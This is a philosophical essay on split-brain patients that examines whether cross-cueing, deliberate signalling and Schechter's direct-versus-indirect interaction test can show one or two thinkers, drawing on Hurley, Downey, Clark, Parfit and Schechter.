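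C.C. did better on the same tasks eight years after surgery, though his cues sometimes led him to an answer that was only related to the right one. Downey argues that C.C.'s cueing was automatic because he did not seem to be planning it and his verbal IQ of 65 would have made planning difficult. The second reason is weak, because someone with a low verbal score might still be able to deliberately shake an object to hear what sound it makes.

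Even if Downey has classified each patient correctly, he compared different people at different times rather than following one person from novice to expert. C.C. may always have been better at this than R.M. Downey admits that his use of the examples is speculative, since nobody collected them with his hypothesis in mind. He also admits that the researchers who studied the ten o'clock drawing did not investigate whether the patient was coordinating deliberately.

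Downey's account also makes learning gradual, which makes it hard to count centres. At the fourth stage, L.B. supposedly sees at once that he should give himself a cue but still has to decide which one. His signalling is then partly automatic and partly deliberate, and Hurley's criteria do not determine how many centres there are in such a case. Downey allows in a note that the hemispheres might at some point support a single consciousness that is only partly unified, which would fit a gradual change better than a sudden step from two centres to one.

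### What would count as evidence for the account

Downey proposes two ways to test his hypothesis. First, researchers have found that brain activity decreases as people master a new movement, so it should also decrease as a patient masters cross-cueing. Functional brain scanning could detect this, but people have to keep their heads still in a scanner, so Downey suggests studying patients who rely on touch instead. Second, patients' patterns of head and eye movement, which an eye-tracker could record, should differ noticeably between the period just after surgery and later on. Downey adds that his account fails if either the Dreyfus model or the theories of perception he relies on, which treat perceiving as a skilled bodily activity, are wrong.

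According to the abstract of Schechter's "Action unity of consciousness" (*Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, 2025), one of the two kinds of dissociation that first suggested a divided consciousness tends to become rarer and milder over time. Cross-cueing is one possible reason. The abstract mentions another, that information about movement may remain integrated between the hemispheres after surgery.

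Both of Downey's predictions concern whether signalling becomes practised and automatic. Someone who believes that a split-brain subject has two centres of consciousness can accept that it does. Two people who have danced together for years also stop planning their steps, and a brain scan might show less effort in each of them. If the predictions came true, they would support the claim that patients learn a skill, but they would not show that the skill unites two consciousnesses rather than just helping them cooperate.

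### Whether consciousness divides only in the laboratory

Downey's account would help settle an older dispute. Charles Marks (1981) and Michael Tye (2003) held that a split-brain subject's consciousness is unified in everyday life and divides only during experiments. Their view fits how normally these patients behave outside the laboratory, but it also seems to require a second centre of consciousness to appear when the experiment starts and vanish when it ends.

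Nagel had already rejected this idea in 1971. Nothing about sitting in front of a screen changes the patient's brain, so he thought it ad hoc to suppose that a second mind comes into existence there. He added that integrated and divided responses are not neatly separated in time, since even during an experiment the patient mostly behaves as one individual. The two halves of his brain fail to cooperate only over the special inputs that reach just one side. In *Divided brains and unified phenomenology* (2005), a review of Tye's book, Tim Bayne repeated the first objection. He found it plausible that the structure of consciousness depends on the structure of the brain, which stays the same when a patient walks into a laboratory. According to Downey, Bayne thought Tye could plausibly avoid the objection only by accepting that things outside the brain can be part of perceptual experience.

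Downey takes this approach. If a patient's movements have taken over the function of his corpus callosum, an experimenter who makes him fixate on a point has interrupted the mechanism that unified his consciousness. Downey compares the experiment to a second, temporary split-brain operation. On his account, the laboratory and ordinary life differ physically in a relevant way, and Nagel and Bayne missed the difference because they looked only in the brain.

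This is a good answer to the charge that the view is ad hoc, if the rest of Downey's account is true, but a weaker answer to Nagel's other objection. Fixation blocks one route for visual information, and during the experiment the patient can still hear his own voice and follow instructions as one person would. So losing that route should produce a limited division at most. Downey could accept that consciousness is partly unified during experiments, but that would differ from the view Marks and Tye defended.

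Sperry's subject presents another problem. When he opens his eyes and sees that he has drawn a dollar sign, the loop is working again. If this restored a single consciousness, we might expect him to recall seeing the dollar sign on the screen, yet he says he must have drawn it by mistake. Downey can reply that the loop unifies only what the subject currently perceives. But if his memories of a minute ago stayed divided, he would still fall short of the ordinary unity that Marks and Tye attributed to him.

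### A cause is not always a part

The most general objection to vehicle externalism is that it confuses causes with constituents. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa made this objection in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2008). Clark (2009) illustrates it in *Spreading the Joy?* with the example of a television. The signal from a transmitter continuously controls the picture, but the transmitter is not part of the equipment in the set that produces the picture. Similarly, a head movement might supply information to both hemispheres without being part of what constitutes the patient's experience.

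Clark agrees that close causal connection is not enough, but denies that he and Chalmers ever relied on it. They appealed to how a notebook guides its owner's behaviour, much as a stored belief does. Hurley can give a similar reply, because her fourth premise concerns things that perform the same function, and a transmitter does not perform the function of a screen. The objection therefore does not refute her principle. Her argument then depends on premise 3, and so on whether a loop through the body could do everything that the corpus callosum does.

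Clark doubts that it could where consciousness is concerned, even though he helped to write the parity principle. He points out that the argument about notebooks dealt with beliefs a person holds while thinking of something else. The information only has to be available when she needs it, and a delay of a few seconds does no harm. Conscious experience may depend on much faster processes. Some neuroscientists believe that the brain combines information into a coherent experience by making separate groups of neurons fire together, to within thousandths of a second.

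The body is too slow to take part in this very fast coordination. Clark borrows from Chris Eliasmith the idea that muscles and limbs act as a low-pass filter, letting slow changes through and blocking fast ones, as a wall lets through more of the bass in music than the treble. If experience depends on such coordination, signals that travel out through the muscles and back through the senses can influence experience but can't be part of what produces it. Clark concludes that the machinery of consciousness is probably all in the head, or at least in the central nervous system.

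Clark reaches this conclusion after rejecting two quicker arguments for it. The first is that a brain in a vat could have all our experiences if scientists gave it the right inputs, so the body cannot be part of what realises them. Clark replies that such a vat would be doing what the body normally does. If the vat also took over from a damaged brain area that normally detects motion, nobody would conclude that this area has no role in seeing motion. The second argument is that we have experiences in dreams without acting on the world, but this shows only that some experiences do not need the active body.

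Clark's reason is therefore empirical, and it depends on a class of theories about timing that might be wrong. If they are right, they cast doubt on Hurley's third premise, because a turn of the head could not coordinate two hemispheres at anything like the speed of nerve fibres. They also bear on Downey's treatment of an experiment. *Split brain* (2017) reports that two patients could respond with either hand to things on either side of the visual field, but could not compare items across the midline. Downey suggests that these patients had nearly mastered constitutive cross-cueing. *Split brain* rejects cross-cueing partly because the responses came too quickly. Downey answers that there is no principled reason to think external mechanisms are slower than the corpus callosum, but the mass of the body is such a reason.

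Clark allows that gestures, though slow, may be part of the process by which someone reasons through a problem, so he does not extend his conclusion to all thinking. A patient's hand movements might therefore be part of a single process of reasoning and deciding, even if they could never unite his experiences. If so, he would be one agent, though he might still be two subjects. Hurley's argument is about consciousness, but it may be stronger when applied to agency.

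Hanna (2011), in *Minding the Body*, answers Clark with the intermediate position that consciousness extends throughout the living body but not beyond the skin. If he is right, a finger tracing letters on a hand could belong to the machinery of a conscious mind, but a pencil drawing could not. Hurley's criteria give no reason to divide cases of coordination through the environment this way, since a patient might trace letters or draw automatically.

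Michael Lockwood, who commented on Hurley's 1993 lecture, objected to her fourth premise. In *Issues of Unity and Objectivity* (1994), he rejects functionalism about the mind, so he gives little weight to her imaginary acallosal person's integrated behaviour. He thinks that what unifies consciousness should be in the same place as what produces it, which is probably the brain. He adds that if external signals from birth could unify two hemispheres, they could also unify conjoined twins whose heads are very close together, which he finds absurd. But he concedes that others might accept the conclusion about twins instead of rejecting the argument.

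Downey leaves the question about twins open. He mentions that brain processes may have to be physically close to form a single system, and that a split-brain subject's hemispheres still share their connections below the cortex, unlike the brains of most twins. This helps explain why we feel differently about the two cases. It also weakens his argument, because it suggests that the undivided lower brain does some of the unifying he attributes to the loop.

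### Why the level should matter

Even if a loop outside the brain can help to unify a mind, it does not follow that it does so when its use is automatic but not when its use is deliberate. Downey concedes that Hurley assumed this distinction without arguing for it, and he offers his own defence of it.

Downey uses the philosopher Ned Block's notion of access consciousness, in which a person is conscious of something if the information is available to guide what she thinks, does and says. According to Downey, the contents of each hemisphere guide thought and action separately while cross-cueing is deliberate. Once it becomes automatic, he says, they do so jointly, and the patient has one centre of access consciousness instead of two.

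Downey's own examples do not support this. When R.M. struck the table with the ashtray, he could immediately say what it was. If that was a deliberate cue, as Downey supposes, then deliberate cueing made the information available for speech. C.C.'s cueing was supposedly automatic, yet some of his answers were only close to correct. The deciding factor in Downey's defence is how much information gets across and how reliably, which is separate from whether anyone meant to send it. He therefore ends up supporting a test of access unity, which is the availability of several contents together for reasoning, report and the control of action. Practice may improve access unity, but access unity does not consist in the cueing being automatic. Using this test to decide whether the patient's experiences belong together in how they feel would also require a reason to think that access is a guide to this.

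A better defence of Hurley would start from the fact that someone who decides to pass on a word could have decided to withhold it or send a different one. Nobody makes such decisions about what crosses an intact corpus callosum. If one part of a patient can choose whether the other will find something out, the two seem to have separate standpoints, as two people ordinarily do. This explains why deliberate signalling can be a sign of two agents, though not a certain one, since people also deliberately leave notes for themselves.

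### Whose deliberation it is

The first criterion faces a further difficulty, because deliberation needs someone to do it. If the chin-pointing was deliberate, the obvious person to have deliberated is N.G., the woman taking the test. She noticed that she was having trouble and found a way round it. That is one agent solving a problem, yet Hurley's criterion treats it as evidence for two centres. To count it as evidence for two, we have to say that something smaller than N.G. deliberated, such as a thinker associated with one hemisphere. But then we have assumed what the criterion was supposed to help us find out.

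Asking whether the signalling is "accessible at the personal level" raises the same problem. Suppose the experimenter asks the man who traced C-A-T on his hand why his finger moved, and he replies that he has no idea. His left hemisphere controls his speech and might have no information about the plan. If we treat his answer as the whole man's, the tracing was automatic and he has one consciousness. If we think his right hemisphere supports a thinker who cannot speak, the tracing may have been deliberate, and he has two. The result depends on whom we count as a possible deliberator before we apply the criterion.

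Hurley could reply that her criteria were only meant to be evidence, and that we can often recognise deliberation before we know who is deliberating. A pause is one sign. It would be stronger evidence if the tracing stopped as soon as the man said "cat", or if he tried a different method when the experimenter held his finger still. Such behaviour would be good evidence that the signal had a purpose, and observers could agree on this even if they disagreed about the number of agents.

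This reply preserves the distinction between deliberate and automatic signals, but it does not show that the distinction tells us how many agents there are. One agent with a memory problem and two agents with a communication problem could both pause, stop when the message arrived and change their methods. To tell the two cases apart, we would need to know whether the sender can decide to send the message without the receiver taking part in the decision.

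## Deliberate signals within one agent and automatic coordination between people

Hurley's criteria treat deliberate signalling as evidence of two centres of consciousness and automatic signalling as evidence of one. They could help us count agents too, but only if deliberate signals usually pass between agents and automatic ones usually stay within a single agent. There are ordinary cases of every combination:

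| | Deliberate | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | A woman leaves a note for herself, or a man with a failing memory writes an address in his notebook | A Tetris player turns a falling shape and sees whether it will fit |
| Several agents | One early human tells another that there is no food in the cave | Two people side by side in rocking chairs fall into step |

Nobody doubts that two people can signal to each other on purpose. The other combinations need more explanation, because each can look like a special case that Hurley could set aside.

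### Notes, notebooks and talking to oneself

A woman who has to post a parcel in the morning sticks a note to her front door. She writes it on purpose, in words she will understand, and puts it where she will see it. The next day she reads it and picks up the parcel. The information left her through her hand and came back through her eyes, but she was one agent throughout.

The owner of the notebook in Clark and Chalmers's *The Extended Mind* (1998) depends on such notes all the time. Otto, as they call him, has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns. When he hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she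 thought about it. They identify four features of the case that make this plausible:

- Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary, since someone might acquire a belief through subliminal perception or tampering with her memory.

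One objection is that Otto has to look at his notebook, whereas Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that this begs the question, because if Otto and the notebook form one system, information passing between them stays inside it and is more like introspection than perception. The reply shows that the objection is not decisive, but it gives no independent reason to think that they form one system. Clark and Chalmers argue both that a device such as a calculator can belong to a person's cognitive processing and that beliefs can lie outside the brain. The philosopher Brie Gertler calls the second claim more contentious.

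Otto is one agent whether the notebook is part of his mind, holding some of his memory, or only a useful tool, so we don't have to settle that question to count agents. He writes in it deliberately in both cases.

Hurley could object that notes carry information from an earlier time to a later one, whereas a patient's hemispheres exist side by side. Dennett's story in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) about how people began talking to themselves is closer to her problem. An early human is stuck on a task and asks for help when nobody is near enough to hear. Hearing her own question prompts her to answer it, as someone else's question would. Her brain already holds the answer, but the part that needs it has no direct connection to the part that stores it. Speaking and hearing provide what Dennett calls a "virtual wire" between them.

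The first time is an accident, but once she finds the habit useful she can do it on purpose. Dennett thinks drawing could work the same way. Someone idly draws two parallel lines on the floor of a cave. The lines remind him of the banks of a river he has to cross that day, and he remembers to take a rope.

Dennett admits that his story is speculative and oversimplified, so it is not evidence of how talking to oneself began. But it does explain why a single agent might want to signal to itself. The agent's internal connections are imperfect, and cutting the corpus callosum makes them much worse.

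Dennett recounts an anecdote about a split-brain patient who pricks himself with the pencil in his left hand. Some nerve fibres for pain run to the hemisphere on the same side of the body, so he can say that the object is sharp, perhaps a pen or a pencil. He then frowns at "pen" and smiles at "pencil". Dennett suggests that this could be a brain finding a way to improve its own communications, which sounds like one agent, but he also writes that the right hemisphere overhears the guess and helps it along, as if there were two. He warns that researchers hoping for such behaviour may have unknowingly embellished these stories.

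### Automatic coordination

In the computer game Tetris, the player has to fit falling shapes together. Clark and Chalmers report measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio showing that turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 100 milliseconds, plus about 200 to select the button, while imagining the same turn takes about 1,000. Players often turn a shape to find out whether it will fit, not only to position it. The hand changes the screen and the eyes pick up the result, so parts of one agent are coordinating through the environment.

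A player has little time to deliberate about each turn, though she presses the button intentionally and could probably explain why. The glance towards a sudden movement is a purer example of automatic coordination. The person doesn't decide to tell herself anything in either case.

Automatic coordination between people is easier to overlook. Psychologists first studied it by having people swing handheld pendulums. *Effects of visual and verbal interaction on unintentional interpersonal coordination* (Richardson, Marsh and Schmidt, 2005) describes two experiments in which pairs of people did a puzzle together while swinging pendulums. The instructions discouraged them from coordinating their swings on purpose but made it easy for them to interact either by sight or by conversation, so the researchers could test which kind of contact affected the rhythm of their movements.

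According to Goodman, Isenhower and colleagues, pendulum research had shown that seeing another person's movements is enough to couple two people's rhythms. But people don't usually swing pendulums together, and there were doubts about how much the method revealed about everyday life, so the group seated people side by side in rocking chairs. Improbable Research's *The 'Rocking Chair Paradigm' [study]* (2020) adds that nobody has to tell the participants to rock, because they enjoy it.

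In *Rocking together*, Richardson, Marsh and colleagues (2007) used rocking chairs to study both intentional and unintentional coordination. They relied on a model of coupled oscillators, which are things that move back and forth in a regular rhythm and affect each other's timing. Each person has a preferred rocking speed, but seeing the other chair makes them rock slightly earlier or later than they otherwise would. These adjustments can bring the two rhythms into a stable relation without either person deciding to coordinate.

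Researchers use the same kind of model for coordination within one person, such as between two limbs. *Psychological research on joint action* reports that the limbs of different people often follow the same mathematical principles as the limbs of one person. An observer with only a recording of the two rhythms might therefore not be able to tell whether one person or two had produced them. Schmidt, Christianson and Carello cite an older description of interacting people as like a single "organism". The comparison fits how they move, but two people who rock in time do not come to share a plan, and either can get up and leave.

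People can move in unison without influencing one another. Zimmermann and colleagues (2018) give the examples of couples whose footsteps become loosely coordinated as they walk and talk, and commuters who sway together on a train. Only the couples clearly illustrate coordination between people, since the commuters sway together largely because the train moves them all.

According to the summary of a US National Science Foundation research grant, people coordinate in this way without being aware of it, and the same processes operate when the moving thing is not a person. Someone in a rocking chair could presumably start rocking in time with a swinging lamp. So two people can coordinate in this way without either recognising the other as a person or sending a message.

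If automatic coordination were enough to make one agent, two people who fall into the same rhythm in rocking chairs would be one agent. Hurley has a good reply to this. She thought that a loop could unify a consciousness only if it served the function that the corpus callosum serves in most people, and matching someone's rhythm does not. But this reply depends on what the loop accomplishes, so the fact that people use it automatically no longer explains much about why there is one agent or two.

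### Parfit's exam

In the cases so far, we already know how many agents there are, but Parfit imagined a case where this is harder to tell. In *Personal Identity* (1971), he supposes that he can disconnect his hemispheres at will, and that each half of his mind can reconnect them. Near the end of a maths exam, he sees two ways of tackling the last problem. He decides to divide his mind, try one method in each half, then reunite the halves and write out the better result. In the later version from *Reasons and Persons*, which Speaks (2018) quotes in *Personal identity and division*, he has fifteen minutes left in a physics exam and divides his mind for ten of them.

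When Parfit disconnects his hemispheres, he has two streams of consciousness. Each seems to continue directly from his earlier single stream, except that he loses half of his visual field and both feeling and control in half of his body. In the stream that controls his right hand, he remembers giving that hand the longer calculation, and he starts on it. He sees his left hand moving, so he knows that he is also working on the other calculation, but he is not aware of doing that work and may wonder how he is getting on. After he reunites his mind, he seems to remember working through both calculations, in each case without being aware of the other. Parfit compares such a life to a river that splits around an island and rejoins.

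In Parfit's story, he writes with his left hand because the calculation requires it, and he happens to see the hand move in his other stream. The movement is not a signal, but we can add one. Suppose that in his left-handed stream he finds that the shorter method fails, and deliberately writes "no good" in large letters where he will see it in the other stream. It is unclear whether he has written a note to himself or sent a message to someone else.

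Parfit says that only one person is involved, because there is one body and the mind soon reunites. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he adds that this view would be less plausible if the division were permanent and the two halves developed differently. His reasons are about persons and do not show that there is only one agent during those ten minutes.

One reason to count him as a single agent is that in both streams he is carrying out a plan he made before he divided his mind, and in each he regards the other calculation as his own work. One reason against is that in each stream he chooses the next step of his calculation without taking part in the choices made in the other. Since either half can bring about reunion, he might even decide in one stream to reconnect his hemispheres while deciding in the other to keep working for another minute. It would be hard to attribute both decisions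 to one agent unless we thought he was being irrational, yet neither stream need contain any mistake in reasoning. His having written "no good" deliberately does not help to settle whether he is one agent or two.

### How strong the evidence is

Hurley offered her criteria as evidence, so a few exceptions do not refute them. Wet pavements are evidence of rain even though people sometimes wash pavements. What matters is how much more likely the evidence is on one hypothesis than on the other. For deliberate signals, we can write this as a ratio:

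P(deliberate signalling | two agents) ÷ P(deliberate signalling | one agent)

The larger the ratio, the more strongly deliberate signalling supports two agents. If it is 1, the signalling supports neither hypothesis.

A person with an intact brain seldom has to tell herself what she can see, because she already has the information. If she were one agent, it would be surprising for one of her hands to regularly spell out words for the rest of her. But a split-brain patient has lost the usual connection between his hemispheres. Even if he is a single agent, he has an excellent reason to pass himself clues, so we should expect deliberate signalling. The ratio is therefore closer to 1 for exactly the people to whom Hurley wanted to apply the test.

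Otto, for example, writes many more notes to himself than Inga does because his memory is worse, not because he is more than one agent. The same may be true of N.G. and her chin-pointing. Deliberate signals would be better evidence of more than one agent only if they had some further feature that we would not expect in messages to oneself.

### Addressing another as another

The test could be repaired by considering how the sender thinks of the recipient. On this version, a signal suggests two agents when the sender treats the recipient as someone else, with beliefs and choices of his own. The woman with the parcel does not do this when she leaves a note on her door, but a friend who leaves the same note for her does.

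Dennett describes what such a signal involves, even for creatures with very little language. Alf, an early human, wants Bob to believe there is no food in the cave. Alf won't bother to say so if he thinks Bob already knows there is some, and Bob will be wary of what Alf says if he suspects that Alf wants to deceive him. Each takes account of what the other might believe and want. By contrast, Otto automatically endorses what he reads in his notebook and does not wonder whether its author had some reason to mislead him.

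The repaired test also handles a case that might otherwise be a problem for the extended mind. Clark and Chalmers suggest that, in an unusually interdependent couple, one partner's beliefs could do for the other what the notebook does for Otto. They cite a newspaper report about the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names, and whose wife Nell rarely forgot them and recognised people for him. When Nell tells John who someone is, she is informing another person who doesn't know, so they are two agents even if part of his memory is in her head.

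If a sender addresses another as another, that is some evidence of a second agent. But the lack of such address doesn't show that there is only one agent, since two people in rocking chairs address nobody.

To apply it to a split-brain patient, we would need stronger evidence than a cue that stops when he gives the right answer. The cues might take account of a mistaken belief that affected only his speech, or he might question a cue aloud as we might question a stranger's claim. The frown at "pen" and the smile at "pencil" respond to a guess, but people also frown when they hear themselves get something wrong.

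Better evidence would come from a conflict of interests. An experimenter could show a picture to the patient's right hemisphere and offer two kinds of reward. In some trials, the patient would be rewarded for naming the picture aloud, so cueing the left hemisphere would help. In others, he would be rewarded only if his left hand chose correctly and he could not name the picture. If the cues stopped or became misleading in the second kind of trial, this would suggest that their source could treat the speaker as a rival. The experimenter would have to rule out that the patient had simply learned which movements brought a reward. Given Dennett's warning about anecdotes, she should also record every trial and have people unaware of the experiment's aim judge which movements were cues.

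Even misleading signals would not prove that the sender and receiver are separate agents. Some people set their bedside clocks ten minutes fast to get themselves out of bed. They are trying to deceive themselves, and have carefully considered their own beliefs and choices in doing so.

### Cases the repaired test leaves undecided

Another of Parfit's cases, which Speaks discusses alongside the exam, shows how closely a message to oneself can resemble a message to another person. Some sleeping pills make people forget the last half hour before they fell asleep. Suppose Parfit has taken one, and during this half hour he solves a practical problem and decides what to do. He will not remember his decision in the morning, so he writes a letter explaining it and leaves it where he is sure to find it. Parfit says that he has to communicate with himself "as if I was communicating with someone else".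 He had taken such pills himself, and once found such a letter under his razor.

In the letter, Parfit takes account of what its reader will not know and tries to influence what he will choose. If these are the signs of addressing another, the letter has them, although we would ordinarily say that one man wrote and read it. A defender of the repaired test can point out that Parfit thinks of the reader as himself and so does not address him *as another*. That is true, and the word "I" in the letter might show it. But a split-brain patient's cues are usually movements such as a frown or a pinprick, which contain no "I" or "you". An experimenter could find that a cue suited its recipient without finding out whether the sender took the recipient to be someone else.

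The exam case remains undecided for a different reason. When Parfit writes "no good" for the other stream to see, he believes he is writing to himself, so the test gives no evidence of a second agent. This does not show that there is only one agent, because the test can provide evidence for a second agent but not against one.

Senders can also be mistaken about who the recipient is. A man might reply to an anonymous question on a noticeboard, thinking he is writing to a stranger, because he has forgotten that he pinned it there himself. Parfit discusses a similar case in *Reasons and Persons*. Surgeons have transplanted the halves of a man's brain into two bodies, and many years later the resulting people play tennis without recognising each other. On one view he considers, a single person is playing against himself, and each half of his mind wrongly believes that the opponent is someone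 else. Parfit rejects this view because what we mean by "person" does not allow a stranger across the net to be another part of oneself. He seems right about the tennis players, but they are two people because they have separate bodies and have led separate lives. Their belief that they are strangers results from this, and would not have made them two on its own.

The repaired test could lead to the opposite mistake about a split-brain patient. Suppose his body contains two thinkers that make their own decisions, but each believes that it does everything the body does. When one of them traced a word on the back of a hand, it would think it was reminding itself. Neither would ever address the other as a separate thinker, so the test would give us no reason to believe there were two, however independently they made their decisions.

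## Schechter's test: whether mental states interact only through behaviour and perception

Schechter's test does not depend on what a sender thinks of the recipient. It concerns the route by which one mental state affects another.

In *The Subject in Neuropsychology*, Schechter (2015) reconstructed this idea from early research on split-brain subjects. The researchers thought the hemispheres worked independently because each affected the other through behaviour and sensation. Two people's minds affect each other in the same way. If a woman wants her neighbour to know what she has seen, she has to do something he can see, hear or feel.

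This may be why split-brain subjects seem to have two minds, but it does not show that they do. A woman who sticks a note to her front door also affects herself through behaviour and sensation, and she has only one mind. Schechter's later work contains an argument that distinguishes these cases.

### The argument for two thinkers

Schechter uses the word "thinker" for anything that perceives, believes, makes decisions and has experiences. She calls her two candidates R and L. R is the whole person minus the left hemisphere, and L is the whole person minus the right hemisphere. In outline, Schechter argues as follows:

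1. A thinker is a system that thinks.
2. Thinking is a collection of causal activities, such as forming beliefs from what one perceives and forming intentions from what one believes and wants.
3. These activities involve percepts (states of perceiving something), beliefs, intentions and other kinds of mental state. What makes a state one of these kinds is partly how it can directly interact with others.
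4. After split-brain surgery, direct interaction takes place largely within each hemisphere, and states in different hemispheres interact mainly indirectly.
5. So the activities that make up thinking go on within R and within L more nearly than they do across the whole subject.
6. So R and L are thinkers more than the whole subject is.

Someone could reject the first step by saying that a thinker is just an animal with psychological capacities, and that biology alone determines how many animals there are. A split-brain subject is one animal, so on this view he is one thinker whatever happens between his hemispheres. Schechter does not try to refute this view, though she thinks it is hard to hold consistently in practice. She addresses her conclusion to the philosophers who argue about how many persons a split-brain subject is, and she observes that they have always agreed that psychology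 should settle the matter.

The third step depends on the distinction between direct and indirect interaction. Two mental states interact indirectly when one influences the other through action and perception, and directly when the influence does not pass through them. In Schechter's example, a woman believes that her hairbrush is under the bed, so she looks there and sees it. Her belief has helped to cause a percept. Yet most people would say that percepts cause beliefs and not the other way round, and it wouldn't occur to them that the hairbrush case is an exception. Schechter thinks this is because they have only direct interaction in mind, whereas the woman's belief influenced her percept by leading her to move and look.

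Beliefs may sometimes affect percepts directly. A man convinced that someone is following him might hear footsteps that aren't there. But this has to be unusual. If beliefs directly produced percepts as regularly as percepts produce beliefs, Schechter says, we would have discovered that there are no percepts or beliefs. We can't use indirect interactions to identify what kind of state something is, because almost any state can lead to almost any other through actions and their results.

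The fourth step is a claim about the brain. In an experiment that Schechter describes, the subject picks out a picture of a key with his left hand and a picture of a ring with his right, but does not pick a picture of a keyring with either. He can say "key" once he sees which card his left hand has chosen. So a percept in his right hemisphere led to a judgement in his left, but only through a movement and a second percept. In an intact brain, seeing a key is normally enough to judge that there is one.

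The conclusion is comparative because R and L together make up the whole subject, so whatever thinking they do also goes on in him. iCog's *split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* goes further, presenting a view on which both hemispheres are conscious and the brain they compose is conscious too, because of their consciousness and the relations between them. In split-brain experiments those relations change, and the whole becomes less unified. Schechter's premises are compatible with this view, since they support only the claim that R and L meet the conditions for being a thinker better than the whole subject does, and he might still meet them well enough to count as one.

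### Why R and L are not the hemispheres

Schechter identifies the two thinkers with R and L, rather than more simply with the hemispheres, because of evidence from hemispherectomy, an operation in which surgeons remove or disable an entire hemisphere. People can still think after this operation. R has the same internal structure and capacities as someone who has lost the left hemisphere, and L has those of someone who has lost the right. We have no comparable evidence about a hemisphere on its own. The definition is also consistent with Hornsby's point that a hemisphere without an arm does not draw anything, since R has an arm.

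R and L overlap a great deal, because they share the lower brain and the rest of the body. Schechter treats her definition as a first approximation. She thinks some structures below the cortex might belong to R rather than L, and even some parts of the left hemisphere might belong to R. A body part can belong to a thinker in more than one sense. Suppose that only R could move or feel the left hand. The hand would be R's for the purpose of explaining its movements, but it would also be L's in the sense that handcuffing it to a table would keep L in the room.

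In an online discussion of the argument with Schechter, the philosopher Luke Roelofs pointed out that we seem to need some idea of what a thinker is before we can ask which parts are related to it in the right way. Schechter replied that we identify thinkers by going back and forth, picking out candidates by their physical boundaries and then revising the list based on how they behave. Anyone who hears about the behaviour of split-brain subjects also hears about the cut, and so already has two physically separate objects in mind as candidates.

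Schechter's test has an advantage over Hurley's first criterion, which required us to decide who was deliberating before we could count. An experimenter can find out whether information in one hemisphere affects what the other does without deciding who, if anyone, is perceiving it. The test also doesn't require noticeably different characters, which some philosophers assumed two minds would need. Schechter says that R and L could be exactly alike and still be distinct thinkers, as long as their states didn't interact as the states of a single mind do.

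### Deciding independently

Schechter also claims that R and L are two agents only if each has intentional autonomy, the capacity to make decisions independently of the other. Hurley's criteria omit this condition.

Acting independently is much harder than deciding independently when two agents share a body. Schechter thinks that R and L can probably each begin an action against the other's will, but that neither can easily finish one unless the other at least tolerates it. Similarly, one rider on a tandem bicycle can decide to stop for lunch while the other decides to go on, but neither can easily carry out the decision if the other resists.

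She has two reasons for thinking that R and L have this autonomy. First, they seem able to interact directly more than they have to. Second, the direct interaction that survives between the hemispheres in the control of movement seems to take place at a fairly low level, not between intentions. The riders' legs likewise have to move together because their pedals share a chain, but the chain does not carry one rider's plans to the other.

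*Split brain* took the opposite view, arguing that each patient remained one agent because patients could respond with either hand. Schechter replies that both hemispheres might be able to control either hand, or that one might shape the hand for pointing while the other steered it. She accepts that other studies clearly show some direct motor interaction, but argues that motor integration would have to reach the level of decisions to make a patient a single agent.

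Motor integration might still matter to consciousness. In *Consciousness after split-brain surgery*, Schechter and Bayne (2021) distinguish a conception of conscious unity based on agency from one based on experience. According to the University of Maryland's summary of her 2025 paper, Schechter proposes a new relation of unity that might persist after the surgery, and asks whether it is a genuine kind of conscious unity. She could accept that it is and still hold that R and L decide separately.

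All this assumes that R makes decisions. Peter Godfrey-Smith, in a review of Schechter's book, considers the possibility that it does not. Some people whose brains are not split have an "anarchic" hand that behaves compulsively. Perhaps a split-brain subject's left hand writes on his right hand in the same way, expressing what the right hemisphere has understood without trying to pass it on. Godfrey-Smith thinks the writing is too well directed for that, because the finger writes on the right hand and not on the table or the left leg. Experimenters have sometimes had to say "Don't write!"

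He concludes that some cases probably involve two minds. The well-aimed writing is good evidence that the right side of the brain can do something intelligent with information that the speaking side lacks. Concluding that there are two agents also requires the claim that the patient's hemispheres do not decide together what to do.

### Thoughts that pass through the body in everyone

Roelofs raised a more general problem with the distinction between direct and indirect interaction. If "action" included mental actions, such as concentrating or trying to remember a name, far too many interactions within an ordinary mind would be indirect. Limiting it to muscular action may not solve the problem, because ordinary thinking may depend on muscles too. People might recognise their own emotions only after sensing changes in their faces or hormones, and they might use the larynx to understand speech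 or talk silently to themselves. If indirect interaction were a sign of two minds, everyone who felt afraid or talked to herself might have two.

Schechter replies that indirect interaction is not even weak evidence of two minds, because it happens all the time within one. What a woman sees this morning may depend on a decision she made years ago about where to live. Many states also should not affect each other directly. A desire for rain should not directly produce the belief that it is raining, so the absence of this effect between two hemispheres is not evidence of two minds. But percepts in one hemisphere also fail to produce perceptual judgements in the other, and that is evidence of two minds.

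Schechter's argument for two thinkers therefore requires each system to be complex enough to be a thinker even if the other did not exist. It also requires that mental states in one system be unable to interact directly with states in the other in the ways they can interact with states in their own system.

She applies this to an extreme theory of emotion. Suppose that fear always consists of seeing something, a bodily reaction, a sensation of that reaction, and a thought about what caused it. The percept and the thought would then interact only indirectly, but this would not mean that they belonged to different thinkers. A visual system cannot want or decide anything, so it is not a thinker. Suppose we expand both the visual system and the system that had the thought until each includes enough of the brain to be a thinker. In an ordinary person, the first system's percepts will reliably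 give rise to judgements in the second, so the two systems fail the second condition.

The reply also deals with the cases that caused trouble for Hurley. Otto's notebook affects him only when he reads it, but the notebook could not think without him, so they are not two thinkers. The woman who left herself a note still has most of the beliefs and plans she had the night before, and these affect her thinking without the note. Two people in rocking chairs meet both conditions for being two thinkers, even if they rock in perfect time, because each can think without the other and their minds affect each other only through what they do and sense.

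Roelofs noticed that the test allows some direct interaction between different minds, provided it is not systematic enough to make them one. Schechter agreed, and thinks this may happen in the Hogan twins, whose brains are physically joined. The result of the test therefore depends on how much direct interaction there is and of what kinds. Schechter offers no threshold, which matters a good deal for split-brain subjects, though not for most pairs of people, who have no direct interaction at all.

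### The connections that surgery leaves intact

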